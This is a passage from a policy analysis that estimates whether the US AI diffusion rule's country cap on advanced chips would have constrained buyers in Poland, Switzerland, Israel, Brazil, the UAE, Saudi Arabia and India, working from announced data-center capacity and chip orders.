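Four of the halvings would have made the cap irrelevant for this country. The result would have been far less sensitive for a country with the same percentages but 2 GW planned. That country would have started at 11 times the cap, and halving its capacity, AI share and ordinary-licence share together would still have left it a third over. The method is therefore reliable for countries with very large or very small plans, but unreliable for those planning a few hundred megawatts.

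### The uncertain inputs

Developers have announced far more than they have built. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracked about 2.07 million GB200 and GB300 chips worldwide up to 1 July 2026. Just under 5% were running, 15% were at the installation stage, and the other 80% had only been announced. Many of those will still arrive, so 5% is not a completion rate, but treating announcements as purchases would have greatly overstated the number of chips in place by mid-2026. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, give a similar warning about the planned systems in their dataset.

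Announced chip counts are no more reliable. The French company Sesterce announced 500,000 chips in 600 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip, which is too little for Blackwell chips such as the GB200. In its table of clusters, Epoch AI accepted the power figure and reduced the count to 300,000. Many of the table's other chip counts also come from announced power, so they can't serve as an independent check on a calculation that starts from megawatts.

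Analysts often guess the AI share from the building's design. A GB300 rack needs far more power and cooling than a rack of ordinary servers, so a site designed for 130 kW per rack is probably meant for AI. The design shows what the operator could install, but the operator may still use part of the site for something else.

Ownership mattered most under this rule, but it is harder to establish. Data-center companies often rent space to tenants who bring their own chips, and a site's location doesn't show whether those tenants could get validated. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the new rule, RAND's Lennart Heim asked whether other countries were really buying AI chips or whether it was "mostly Microsoft, Amazon, and other hyperscalers [the largest cloud companies] deploying globally". He said answering this would take data on how chips move around the world.

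The arrival year also rules out many of the largest projects. Six of the largest planned clusters in Epoch AI's table were in capped countries, and each would have needed at least ten times as many chips as one country's cap allowed. Five were due to be completed between 2028 and 2031. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that most of the ten countries they studied take two to three years to get from project approval to running chips. A developer that got approval in January 2025 would therefore have been installing chips between early 2027 and early 2028, around the end of the cap period.

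The cutoff was not quite that sharp, because BIS counted chips when it licensed them, so a data center opening in early 2028 might have needed its licences in 2027. A developer who delayed would also have bought newer chips with more TPP per megawatt, which would have partly offset the effect of the delay.

### Estimates across countries

Harithas made the broadest public comparison, using SemiAnalysis's data-center model, a commercial database that tracks individual sites and forecasts their capacity. The United States had over half of the world's AI data-center capacity, and Tier 1 as a whole had more than 75%. Nine of the 18 Tier 1 partners had more than 1 GW planned, compared with only four capped countries.

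By the power figures above, one gigawatt of AI capacity could power 14 caps' worth of H100s or 37 caps' worth of GB300s. With that much capacity, each of those four countries would have needed 93% to 97% of it in exempt hands to stay within the cap. Harithas sometimes gives a country's total data-center capacity and sometimes only the part for AI, so the four may have had less than 1 GW each for AI. If only half of a gigawatt was for AI, the exempt share would still have had to be 86% to 95%.

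Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used the same database but expected less disruption. They estimated that purchases of AI chips would directly account for more than 5 GW of computing capacity in capped countries by 2027. That is enough to power about 79 full country caps of H100s or 200 of GB300s, and Harithas's count suggests that a handful of countries had most of it. But Patel and colleagues thought much of this capacity was not at risk. They expected American cloud companies to take over some projects as validated users and other demand to move to Tier 1 countries, so total chip shipments might hardly change.

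These two readings are compatible, because the cap could have been binding on a Malaysian or Indian buyer even if Nvidia sold the same chip to Microsoft instead. Both readings rest on the same data, so their agreement about where the capacity was is not independent confirmation.

Patel and colleagues also dismissed "sovereign AI", meaning computing clusters that governments subsidize for local universities, hospitals and companies, as too small a market to matter on a world scale. That is true, but the cap was also small on a world scale. On ChinaTalk, the RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich spoke of governments considering $5 billion to $10 billion for data centers. Pilz and colleagues estimated that Colossus's hardware cost about $35,000 per chip. At that price, a full cap of H100s with servers and networking would have cost around $1.7 billion. A government with a budget in Goodrich's range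 could have exceeded its cap even after paying for the buildings.

Heim thought 50,000 H100s was "a lot of chips" and noted that, until recently, few clusters had more than 20,000. Data on the location of AI hardware support this for most countries. Pilz and colleagues found AI supercomputers totaling 50,000 H100-equivalents across the European Union as of March 2025, which is about one country's cap. Their dataset covered only 10% to 20% of world capacity, so the real EU total was perhaps 250,000 to 500,000. That total includes the ten EU members in Tier 1, among them Germany and France.

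Little had changed in Europe by 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU's share of advanced AI computing at less than 5%. They also found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. If countries that rich had no major known concentration, most of the roughly 143 capped countries were unlikely to need 50,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

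A single company could change that, though. The largest group of Blackwell chips without Nvidia's Grace processor that Air Street Press found in operation was Deutsche Telekom's 10,000 in Munich. If they were all B200s, they would have used 46% of a country cap. The French AI developer Mistral had a cluster of 13,800 GB300s that came online around the same time. Those chips had a combined 828 million TPP, so a similar cluster in Warsaw or Vienna would have slightly exceeded the cap by itself.

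The capped countries therefore fall into three groups, according to how much AI capacity they would have had outside exempt channels by the end of 2027:

| New AI capacity needing ordinary licences | Would the cap have been binding? | Likely members |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 27 MW | No, unless buyers chose chips newer than the GB300 | Most capped countries |
| About 27 to 70 MW | Depends on the chips | Countries with one or two large clusters |
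| Above about 70 MW | Yes, unless the government got a higher cap | Countries with gigawatt-scale plans and many unvalidated buyers |

### Poland, Switzerland, Israel and Brazil

Poland would probably have stayed under its cap, but by less than its government's forecast suggests. If it had bought a tenth of its cap in 2025 (79 million TPP, or about 7 MW of H100s) and its purchases had then grown 2.5-fold each year, the recent pace of world sales, its three-year total would have been 770 million TPP, just under the cap. Some of those chips would have come through exempt channels and not counted toward the cap.

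The most likely source of a sudden jump was the European Commission's plan to support very large AI clusters, which it calls gigafactories. A site in Poland could have used up that country's cap, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that construction had not begun anywhere. Even if construction had started promptly, most of the chips would have arrived after 2027.

State of AI Report's *Compute Index* lists 10,752 GH200s in Alps, a public supercomputer in Switzerland. The GH200 combines an H100-class chip with a CPU, so Alps has about 170 million TPP, a fifth of the cap. Alps would not have counted toward the cap because it opened in 2024. But a successor with the same number of GB300s, bought before 2028, would have used 645 million TPP, leaving only 18% of the cap for every other Swiss buyer without an exemption. Switzerland could therefore have reached its limit largely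 by replacing one machine.

It is harder to tell whether the cap would have bound Israel, because Harithas gives no capacity figure for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended better treatment for Israel, India and Poland because they were major US partners, which doesn't show whether they would have run short of chips. The answer for Israel would have depended largely on American companies. Nvidia has a large engineering workforce there, and a 30 MW cluster of GB300s for its own researchers could have used up the entire cap. Nvidia could have avoided this by becoming a validated end user. The exemption for AI hardware developers would not have covered AI training.

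Brazil had by far the largest plans of the four. Scala Data Centers, a Brazilian developer, was expanding its São Paulo campus beyond 350 MW and had proposed a 4.75 GW "AI City" costing more than $90 billion. Harithas expected the rule to undercut these plans significantly.

The São Paulo campus is the better test because it was much more likely to fill up by 2027. If half of the 350 MW was for AI, the cap would have bound once tenants with ordinary licences filled 16% of that half with GB300s, or 40% with H100s. Whether that happened would have depended on who Scala's tenants were. Patel and colleagues attributed much of the growth in Brazilian data centers to American cloud companies, whose chips would have been exempt from the cap after validation.

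At full size, the AI City would have run into other limits before the country cap. It had land next to an idle 3 GW substation, with unused wind and hydroelectric power nearby, but it still needed an investor. The full campus could have held 3.4 million H100s, but even as validated owners, the five largest American companies together could have placed only about a million H100-equivalents in Brazil under the 7% rule at the end of 2025. The country cap could have limited a small first phase, though, because 1% of the campus (48 MW) would have been enough for GB300s equal to 1.7 times the cap.

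## The cap against Emirati and Saudi plans

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia announced their largest AI projects just after the Trump administration set the cap aside. Those projects would have exceeded the cap many times over, but nobody planned them with the cap in force. The plans already public in January 2025 were smaller, and the best documented ones belonged to American companies, which could have obtained validated end-user status and built outside the cap.

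### Plans known in January 2025

In March 2024, Amazon announced a Saudi cloud region, a group of data centers serving one area. ServerNews' *Saudi Arabia is being turned into a major AI hub* (2026) puts the investment at $5.3 billion and the opening in December 2026. A cluster of 13,000 GB300s, enough to match the country cap, costs around $1 billion, so Amazon would have reached the cap by spending a fifth of that budget on AI. With universal validation, the chips would have counted toward Amazon's 7% limit instead.

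Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, and in December 2024 Axios reported that the US had licensed chip exports to a Microsoft-run facility in the Emirates. It is unclear whether chips delivered under that licence in 2025 would have counted toward the cap, because BIS planned to total its licences from 2025 but excluded only chips exported before that year.

The amount of Gulf-owned capacity the cap threatened at that point is harder to estimate, because Harithas's published forecast for 2027 combines the Middle East with Europe and gives no separate figure for the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Harithas nevertheless listed both among the countries that had "staked their AI ambitions on expanded compute access". Patel and colleagues were less worried. They expected the cap to do little harm to G42 because it could keep growing in Tier 1 and obtain licences elsewhere, although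 as an Emirati company it would have needed a licence or a national authorization even in Tier 1.

Patel and colleagues also thought the rule helped Gulf buyers, who had needed a licence for any quantity of advanced chips since 2023. The small-order exemption now let them buy modest quantities without one. Patel and colleagues wrongly wrote that chips within the country cap would also be licence-free. Above the exemption's limit, the cap allowed Gulf companies without validation about 27 MW of GB300s per country, or one medium-sized cluster.

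### The campus in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site that would begin with a 1 GW data center. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies.

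The first gigawatt became Stargate UAE, which G42 (2025) said it was building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the project's cost at $30 billion and says the first 200 MW was due in 2026.

At 2.06 kW per chip, including cooling, 200 MW can power about 97,000 GB300s, whose combined 5.8 billion TPP is 7.4 times the country cap. If cooling in the desert raised the PUE to 1.43, the total would still be 5.7 times the cap, and even a site full of H100s would reach 2.9 times. With GB300s, the full gigawatt would reach about 37 times the cap and the 5 GW campus 184 times, though most of the campus was never likely to open by the end of 2027.

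Press reports in May 2025 also gave a figure of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year for the Emirates. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) described the preliminary agreement more loosely as covering "hundreds of thousands" of chips. The 500,000 figure never became a quota in US regulations. If all the chips had been GB300s, each year's 500,000 would have totaled 30 billion TPP, or 38 country caps, and needed about 1 GW of new data centers.

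Construction has been much slower than that. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the developer had completed two buildings totaling 200 MW. A finished building may not have its chips yet, so this does not show how many chips were running.

According to The Straits Times, officials began to redesign the rest of the campus as a network of sites, some of them underground, after Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates in March 2026. The first phase was to continue with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

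### Humain's orders

Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) traces how its Nvidia plans changed:

- In May 2025, Nvidia announced that Humain planned up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s.
- In November 2025, Humain announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs "or AI infrastructure technologies" in Saudi Arabia and the United States.
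- In October 2026, it announced 84 MW, or about 27,000 GPUs. It planned to begin installing 6,000 B300s in the last quarter of 2026 and to follow them with 21,000 Rubin chips in 2027.

Only the first and last of these can be compared with the cap. The 18,000 GB300s total 1.08 billion TPP, which is 1.4 times the cap but would have fitted under a doubled one. The plan for 600,000 covers two countries, and Humain did not say how many would go to each. It also did not say whether the 84 MW was part of its earlier targets or in addition to them.

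Humain has other suppliers and partners. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were serving customers by early September, without giving their number. AMD, Cisco and Humain planned to add up to 250 MW, with capacity coming online in the second half of 2027, and to reach 1 GW in total by 2030.

Humain and the developer DataVolt had begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). *Gulf data center projects press ahead despite war risks* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, put Humain's total plans above 6 GW and reported that the company was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Stargate UAE's cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for less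 than 100 MW, so the 6 GW figure is a poor guide to chip purchases before 2028.

### The approvals of November 2025

Chip exports to the Gulf still needed a licence after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, because the requirement from 2023 remained. On 19 November 2025 the administration approved exports to the two national companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

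The approvals, for one company in each country, came to 2.1 billion TPP each at 60,000 TPP per chip. That is 2.7 times the country cap and a third more than the doubled cap. Commerce did not explain how it would convert other chips into GB300s. If it compared them by 8-bit speed instead of TPP, each company could have had only 35,000 GB200s, or 1.4 billion TPP, which is less than the doubled cap.

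The approvals also exceeded the diffusion rule's limit for a nationally validated company at the time, though that limit would have risen above them later in 2026.

Even so, the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 need only about 72 MW. They would have filled little more than a third of the two buildings now complete in Abu Dhabi.

| Plan or approval | Date | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the country cap |
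|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first order, 18,000 GB300s | May 2025 | 1.08 billion | 1.4 |
| UAE–US campus, 5 GW | May 2025 | 145 billion | 184 |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | May 2025 | 29 billion | 37 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Complete December 2026 | 5.8 billion | 7.4 |
| US approval for G42 | November 2025 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 |
| US approval for Humain | November 2025 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 |
| Humain, 6,000 B300s | From late 2026 | 0.36 billion | 0.5 |
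| Humain, 21,000 Rubin chips | Planned for 2027 | 2.9 or 4.2 billion | 3.7 or 5.3 |
| Humain and DataVolt, first 100 MW | Work began by September 2026 | 2.9 billion | 3.7 |

Adding the rows up could count some chips twice, since the approvals may supply chips for the buildings. The rows in megawatts assume that all the chips are GB300s, and the B300s have the same rating as the GB300. Rubin has two figures because its 4-bit speed could be either of two values.

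### Gulf owners and American owners

The Commerce Department's May 2025 release reserves the Abu Dhabi campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. Under the diffusion rule, the users' identity alone would not have exempted the chips, because validation depended on the owner and operator. G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI, and either company or a partner such as Oracle could hold the chips.

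If G42 had owned the chips without validation, the ordinary cap would have covered 27 MW of GB300s, and a doubled cap would have covered 54 MW. With national validation, G42's 2027 allowance of 5.064 billion TPP would have covered about 174 MW, still less than the first 200 MW.

An American owner could have found it just as hard to fill the site alone. A company would have needed about 5.25 million H100-equivalents worldwide to place 200 MW of GB300s in the Emirates under the 7% limit. That is slightly more than Google owned at the end of 2025 and about three times what OpenAI had access to. Oracle was even less promising because, in the judgment of Patel and colleagues in January 2025, it was already far over the limits for universally validated companies.

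Several American companies together could easily have managed the first stage. If the five largest kept their share of world computing power through late 2026, the 7% of their combined computing power allowed in the UAE would have been about 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 1.1 GW of GB300s. Filling Stargate UAE would have taken nearly all of that, and the five companies' allowances would not have been enough to fill the 5 GW campus.

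Whether Humain's 84 MW expansion fit under the Saudi cap could have depended on a single contract. EconoTimes reported that 50 of the 70 MW of Rubin chips would go to an unnamed US customer and 20 MW to Humain's own cloud service. If Humain owned everything in the expansion, it would have needed at least 3.3 billion TPP, or 4.2 caps. If the customer was a validated company that owned and operated its share, Humain would have needed between 1.2 and 1.56 billion. Even the higher figure would have fit under a doubled cap, but it would have left almost nothing for Humain's AMD systems or any other Saudi buyer.

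Amazon's Saudi region is a simpler case because Amazon could have used its own 7% allowance. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported at the end of August that the project was ready to launch that year.

### Whether G42 and Humain could have qualified

The hardest conditions for national validation concerned security, Chinese equipment and military ties. A company's home government probably also needed an arrangement with the US government. According to Patel and colleagues, the company had to give BIS a list of its current customers.

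G42 had already done some of this. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the company removed Huawei equipment to secure Microsoft's investment in 2024, and that it built monitoring into its data centers to US specifications in February 2026. In April 2026, the State Department acknowledged G42's progress on what it called an "already operational Regulated Technology Environment", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The US and the UAE were discussing a shared monitoring system as an additional safeguard.

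G42's ownership might have caused more trouble than its equipment. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. The rule banned military and intelligence ties only with Tier 3 countries, so his role would not have automatically disqualified G42. But officials from four departments had to agree on each validation, and some could have objected to giving the program's largest allowance to a company controlled by a foreign security chief.

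The Trump administration later showed similar caution. In July 2026 it gave G42 and its subsidiary Core42 licence-free access to AI chips, but only until 6 April 2027. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), requires them to become US companies by then or apply again. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported exploratory talks about selling a majority of G42 to American companies. American ownership would have helped less under the diffusion rule, since a company with most of its chips in the Emirates could not have met the 7% limit for universal validation.

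G42 was a plausible candidate for national validation by 2026, though probably not in early 2025, before the US–Emirati agreement and the new monitoring. Humain is harder to judge. Its AMD systems use Cisco networking, which would have helped with the equipment test, but it was still setting up its first large clusters in 2025 and had little record of compliance. Commerce's approval in November 2025 came while BIS was still discussing security requirements with both companies, so it is weak evidence that either would have passed a full assessment.

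### The deals and the doubling provision

Under the doubling provision, a government that agreed to protect chips could gain at most another 790 million TPP. The Emirati deal was much broader on both sides. The Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China, tighten checks on the campus's customers and invest in American Stargate data centers. The Emirati ambassador also listed investments in energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals in his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025). The Next Web put the total investment pledge at $1.4 trillion. The Emirates joined Pax Silica, the State Department's economic security initiative, in January 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

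The Emirates got chips in return, but Commerce did not publish a formula for the quantities. It gave G42 and Humain the same number of chips, much as BIS had given every capped country the same limit without publishing a calculation. In its November 2025 statement, Commerce cited a US–Saudi partnership agreement but did not list what Saudi Arabia had promised.

The July 2026 rule then removed the quantity limit for approved buyers in the Emirates. These were the Emirati government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Approval covers the American companies' subsidiaries but not Emirati state-owned corporations. MGX, another Emirati company, still needs licenses, though BIS said it would review its applications favorably. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*,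 approval does not override the separate restrictions on particular end users and uses.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, whereas validation under the diffusion rule also involved the Departments of Defense and Energy. Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment in July, so Humain still depended on licences.

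An approved American company in the Emirates therefore has more freedom than a universally validated one would have had, because it faces no 7% limit. G42 also has more freedom, but less certainty, because its approval lasts less than nine months. A doubled cap would have applied to every buyer in the country and lasted through 2027, unless relations between the US and Emirati governments broke down.

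### Objections and the case for the deals

The main objection was that Gulf companies might give China access to the chips. Freifeld reported that licences for G42 had been contentious partly because the company could serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told her that licence-free access would end debate about such exports inside the administration. This would reduce oversight, because each licence application gives officials a chance to ask about the customers behind an order.

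Senator Elizabeth Warren also objected to the risk of diversion, and to a possible conflict of interest. She said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump cryptocurrency company. Even if the stake did not influence the decision, it would make it harder for outsiders to trust that officials had weighed the security risks on their merits.

Customer checks cannot protect against war, which is a separate danger. The Straits Times reported that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack in 2026. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming the project as a potential target.

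BIS defended the July rule by citing the Emirates' help against Iran, investment in the United States and improved export controls. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. But Freifeld noted that the Emirates became the only member of its new country group that doesn't belong to the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their restrictions. That makes the Emirates' own enforcement more important, and BIS's praise for that enforcement came in a document justifying looser controls.

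The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the rivalry with China as a "compute marathon" and argues more broadly that the United States needs Gulf partners to build more computing capacity than China can. The Gulf states have money and energy, and American companies would use much of the new capacity. This is a good argument for American-run data centers in the Gulf, but it is less persuasive for chips that G42 or Humain controls, because the benefit to the United States then depends on who their customers are.

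The Middle East Institute also wanted Commerce to publish the security requirements attached to the November approvals. BIS had published its conditions for validated users in the Federal Register. Without the same disclosure for G42 and Humain, outsiders cannot tell which set of requirements was stricter.

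## The cap against Indian plans

The rule changed India's position more than that of the Gulf states, because Indian companies had been buying advanced chips without a licence. After BIS extended its licence requirement in October 2023, the requirement covered three country groups, none of which included India. In 2018 BIS had moved India into Country Group A:5, whose other members are mostly close US allies. Until the diffusion rule put India in Tier 2, an Indian company could order any number of H100s unless it had a parent in a Tier 3 country.

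### Indian reactions

The Indian government said little in public at first. Republic World (2025) quoted unnamed officials who were "evaluating the impact", and reported that the semiconductor industry body IESA expected no significant effect in the short term but worried about uncertainty over licences. *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* (Mathew, 2025) summarized the Financial Express's view that the cap would not affect India because the government initially planned to provide only 10,000 chips.

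Outlook Business' *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission* raised more concern about private projects, such as a 1 GW data center that Reliance and Nvidia planned at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Both views are reasonable because they concern different buyers. The government's 10,000 chips would have used a fifth of the cap if all were H100s, while Reliance would have reached the cap by filling less than 3% of the Jamnagar center with GB300s.

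By April, opinion was more pessimistic. Carnegie India gathered officials, companies and lawyers from both countries, and *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reported a predominant view in India that the rule would hold back American companies' data centers there. An executive from a US chip company told the meeting that India would soon breach the cap and gave two reasons, both weak. The first was that the cap allowed only about 17,000 next-generation chips, but those chips would have had the same total processing performance as 50,000 H100s. The second was the 7% limit on validated American companies, which is separate from the country cap.

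### The IndiaAI Mission's pool

India's government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a target of at least 10,000 chips. Private companies offer chips from their own data centers, and the government subsidizes the rent for startups and researchers instead of buying chips itself. Users pay about 65 rupees an hour per chip, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs* (2026). Adding the mission's totals to the companies' own would therefore count many chips twice.

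| Date | Chips in the pool | What the total included |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 18,693 | 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | 15,916 new chips, and a first-round total revised to 18,417 |
| July 2025 | 34,381 | |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | A further 3,850, including 1,050 Google Trillium TPUs |

CIOTechOutlook's *India Advances AI Mission with Indigenous Models and Enhanced GPU Power* (2025) gives the model counts for the first round. The H100s and H200s total 228 million TPP, or 29% of the cap. The other 4,317 chips add little. A price list from PIB, the government's press office, includes Nvidia's A100 and L40S, which have about a third of an H100's TPP, and the much smaller L4. It also includes AMD's MI300X, which has about a third more TPP than an H100.

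Most of these chips would never have counted against the cap. According to *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a reply to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), 14,461 of the 18,693 were already in the bidders' data centers on 7 February 2025, and sellers had needed no licence to ship them. The reply also lists 656 A100s, equivalent to about 207 H100s, in two older state supercomputers.

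The mix of chips is less clear for the second round, because the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) gives prices for B200s, H200s, Intel's Gaudi chips and others, but no quantities. By mid-2025, the companies had installed about half of the chips they had offered, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. Yotta, the largest contributor, was still waiting for about half of its share.

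The mission alone would not have used up the cap. Between February 2025 and March 2026 the pool grew by 23,770 chips beyond those already installed. If all of them were H100s, they would total 376 million TPP, slightly less than half the cap. Some would also have qualified as small orders. Jio Platforms, part of Reliance, was buying 752 H200s and 268 MI300Xs in mid-2025, which come to about 17.5 million TPP, within the yearly small-order allowance of 26.9 million. Fourteen companies offered chips in the first two rounds, and their small-order allowances add up to roughly 23,800 H100s a year.

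### Yotta and other private buyers

Yotta Data Services, a Mumbai company, matters most to the estimate. Its chief executive, Sunil Gupta, said it owned 60% to 70% of India's GPU capacity, according to a CNBC report republished by Vietnam Star. Its record also shows how far Indian plans can fall short. In a December 2023 press release carried by AAP, Yotta said it planned to have 32,768 GPUs by the end of 2025. In November 2025 its parent company told US regulators that 8,192 H100s were operating, a quarter of the plan, according to the State of AI Report. NVIDIA says on a customer page that Yotta has more than 16,000 H100s, but the lower figure is more reliable because it comes from a securities filing, where misstatements carry legal penalties.

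Yotta had only 4,096 H100s in place when its parent first filed to list its shares, according to Construction World's *Yotta Data Files for $463M Nasdaq IPO*. Its later orders were much larger:

| Owner | Chips | Due | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta | 8,192 B200s | December 2025 to January 2026 | 295 million | 0.4 |
| Yotta | 20,736 Blackwell Ultras (the GB300's generation) | August 2026 | 1.24 billion | 1.6 |
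| AM Intelligence | About 9,000 Rubins | First quarter of 2027 | 1.26 or 1.8 billion | 1.6 or 2.3 |
| Neysa | Up to 9,000, model not stated | From the first quarter of 2027 | 0.14 billion as H100s, 0.54 billion as GB300s | 0.2 or 0.7 |
| Yotta | 45,000 GB300s and 50,000 Rubins | March to June 2027 | 9.7 or 12.7 billion | 12 or 16 |

In The Mainstream's *Yotta Orders 8,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs to Power India's AI Growth*, Gupta promised the B200s by January, but the State of AI Report could not confirm that Yotta had installed them. Outlook Business' *Yotta & Nvidia Announce $3B Deal to Deploy 20,000+ Blackwell Ultra GPUs* gave August 2026 as the target for the second order, which would go in a 60 MW building near Delhi. At 2.06 kW per chip, the order needs about 43 MW, so it would fit within the building's capacity.

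The last row is less certain. Gupta told Business Standard in August that Yotta was "in the process of ordering" these chips for a 120 MW data center in Delhi (*Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs*, 2026). The GB300s alone would need 93 MW. At the 3.3 kW per chip implied by Humain's plans, the Rubins would need another 167 MW, so the data center could hold less than half the order. Even so, if it were filled with GB300s, it would hold 4.4 times the country cap.

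AM Intelligence, part of the Greenko energy group, had gone further and placed a binding order for chips for its first data center in Hyderabad, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin*. Neysa, an Indian cloud company, had a 22 MW site to use. It opened in November, months before the chips were due, according to Makhana Mornings' *STTGDC's Noida opening puts the next stage of AI infrastructure in focus* (2026).

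At its full capacity of one gigawatt, Reliance's Jamnagar site could hold as many GB300s as Stargate UAE. The estimate below excludes Jamnagar because, without a chip order or delivery date, the site's power capacity is weak evidence of chip purchases before 2028.

### American cloud companies in India

Patel and colleagues attributed the rapid growth of India's digital infrastructure largely to American cloud companies and to the wider economy. Microsoft announced a $3 billion investment in India the week before BIS issued the rule, and in December 2025 it promised another $17.5 billion over four years. That same month, Amazon announced that it would invest $35 billion across all its Indian businesses by 2030. These sums cover far more than chips, so they can't be converted into a usable TPP figure.

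In October 2025, Google announced a gigawatt-scale data center hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, as part of a $15 billion investment over five years. With universal validation, Google would have faced only the 7% limit, which would have allowed it about 190 MW of GB300s in India at the end of 2025. If Google had kept its share of world computing power until the end of 2027, the limit would have risen to about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for slightly more than a gigawatt. The limit could therefore have slowed the first phases if Google had built quickly, but it would not have ruled out the whole project.

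Some projects fall between the Indian and American groups. *Индия строит гигантский кластер из 10 000 Nvidia B300* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on a Russian technology site, reported that an Indian infrastructure group would build a 10,000-chip cluster for an American company. Those chips total 600 million TPP, three-quarters of the cap. If the Indian group owned them without validation, they would have counted in full, even with an American customer. India Blooms' *L&T makes big AI push! Vyoma.AI to deploy NVIDIA's powerful B300 GPUs* (2026) reported that the engineering group L&T also had a deal to add B300s in Chennai. The two reports may describe overlapping plans.

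### The year the cap would have run out

Purchases by Indian-owned companies would probably have used up the cap in 2026 on a high assumption and in early 2027 on a low one. Both estimates assume that no Indian company had validated status and that the cap would not have changed what buyers ordered.

The high assumption is that every chip in the mission's pool arrived by March 2026, including Yotta's 8,192 B200s, and that Yotta's Blackwell Ultras arrived on time:

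- 23,770 new chips − 8,192 B200s = 15,578 chips, treated as H100s
- 15,578 × 15,831 = 247 million TPP
- 8,192 × 36,000 = 295 million TPP
- Total by March 2026: 542 million TPP, or 69% of the cap
- 20,736 × 60,000 = 1,244 million TPP in August 2026
- New total: 1,786 million TPP, or 2.3 times the cap

Yotta would have reached the limit with the first fifth of its August delivery.

The low assumption is that only half of the pool's new chips arrived, all of them equivalent to H100s, and that none of Yotta's Blackwell orders did. It includes AM Intelligence's order because that one was binding, and uses the lower of the two Rubin ratings:

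- 11,885 × 15,831 = 188 million TPP by the end of 2026
- 9,000 × 140,000 = 1,260 million TPP in the first quarter of 2027
- Total: 1,448 million TPP, or 1.8 times the cap

This result hardly depends on the first step, since AM Intelligence's order alone exceeds the cap. India would have stayed below the cap through 2027 only if that order and Yotta's had each been delayed until 2028 or cut sharply. Yotta's history makes long delays plausible, but even a quarter of its latest order would be at least three times the cap.

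Both estimates use delivery dates, but licences would have come before delivery. AM Intelligence had placed its order by August 2026, and licensing that order in the autumn would have moved the low estimate into 2026 as well.

Expanding from the 4,096 GPUs it already had to its old target of 32,768 would have used 57% of the cap if Yotta had bought only H100s. The officials and analysts who expected no early shortage were right about 2025. The cap would have begun to restrict Indian companies when they started ordering thousands of Blackwell and Rubin chips.

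### One validated company or a doubled cap

In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, Sahu and Rao (2025) called national validation the "cornerstone" of chip buying for Indian companies. They urged the Indian government to seek it first for strategic projects, but thought approval was implausible without assurances between the Indian and US governments. They also expected the security standards to strain smaller data-center companies.

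| Change | High assumption | Low assumption |
|---|---|---|
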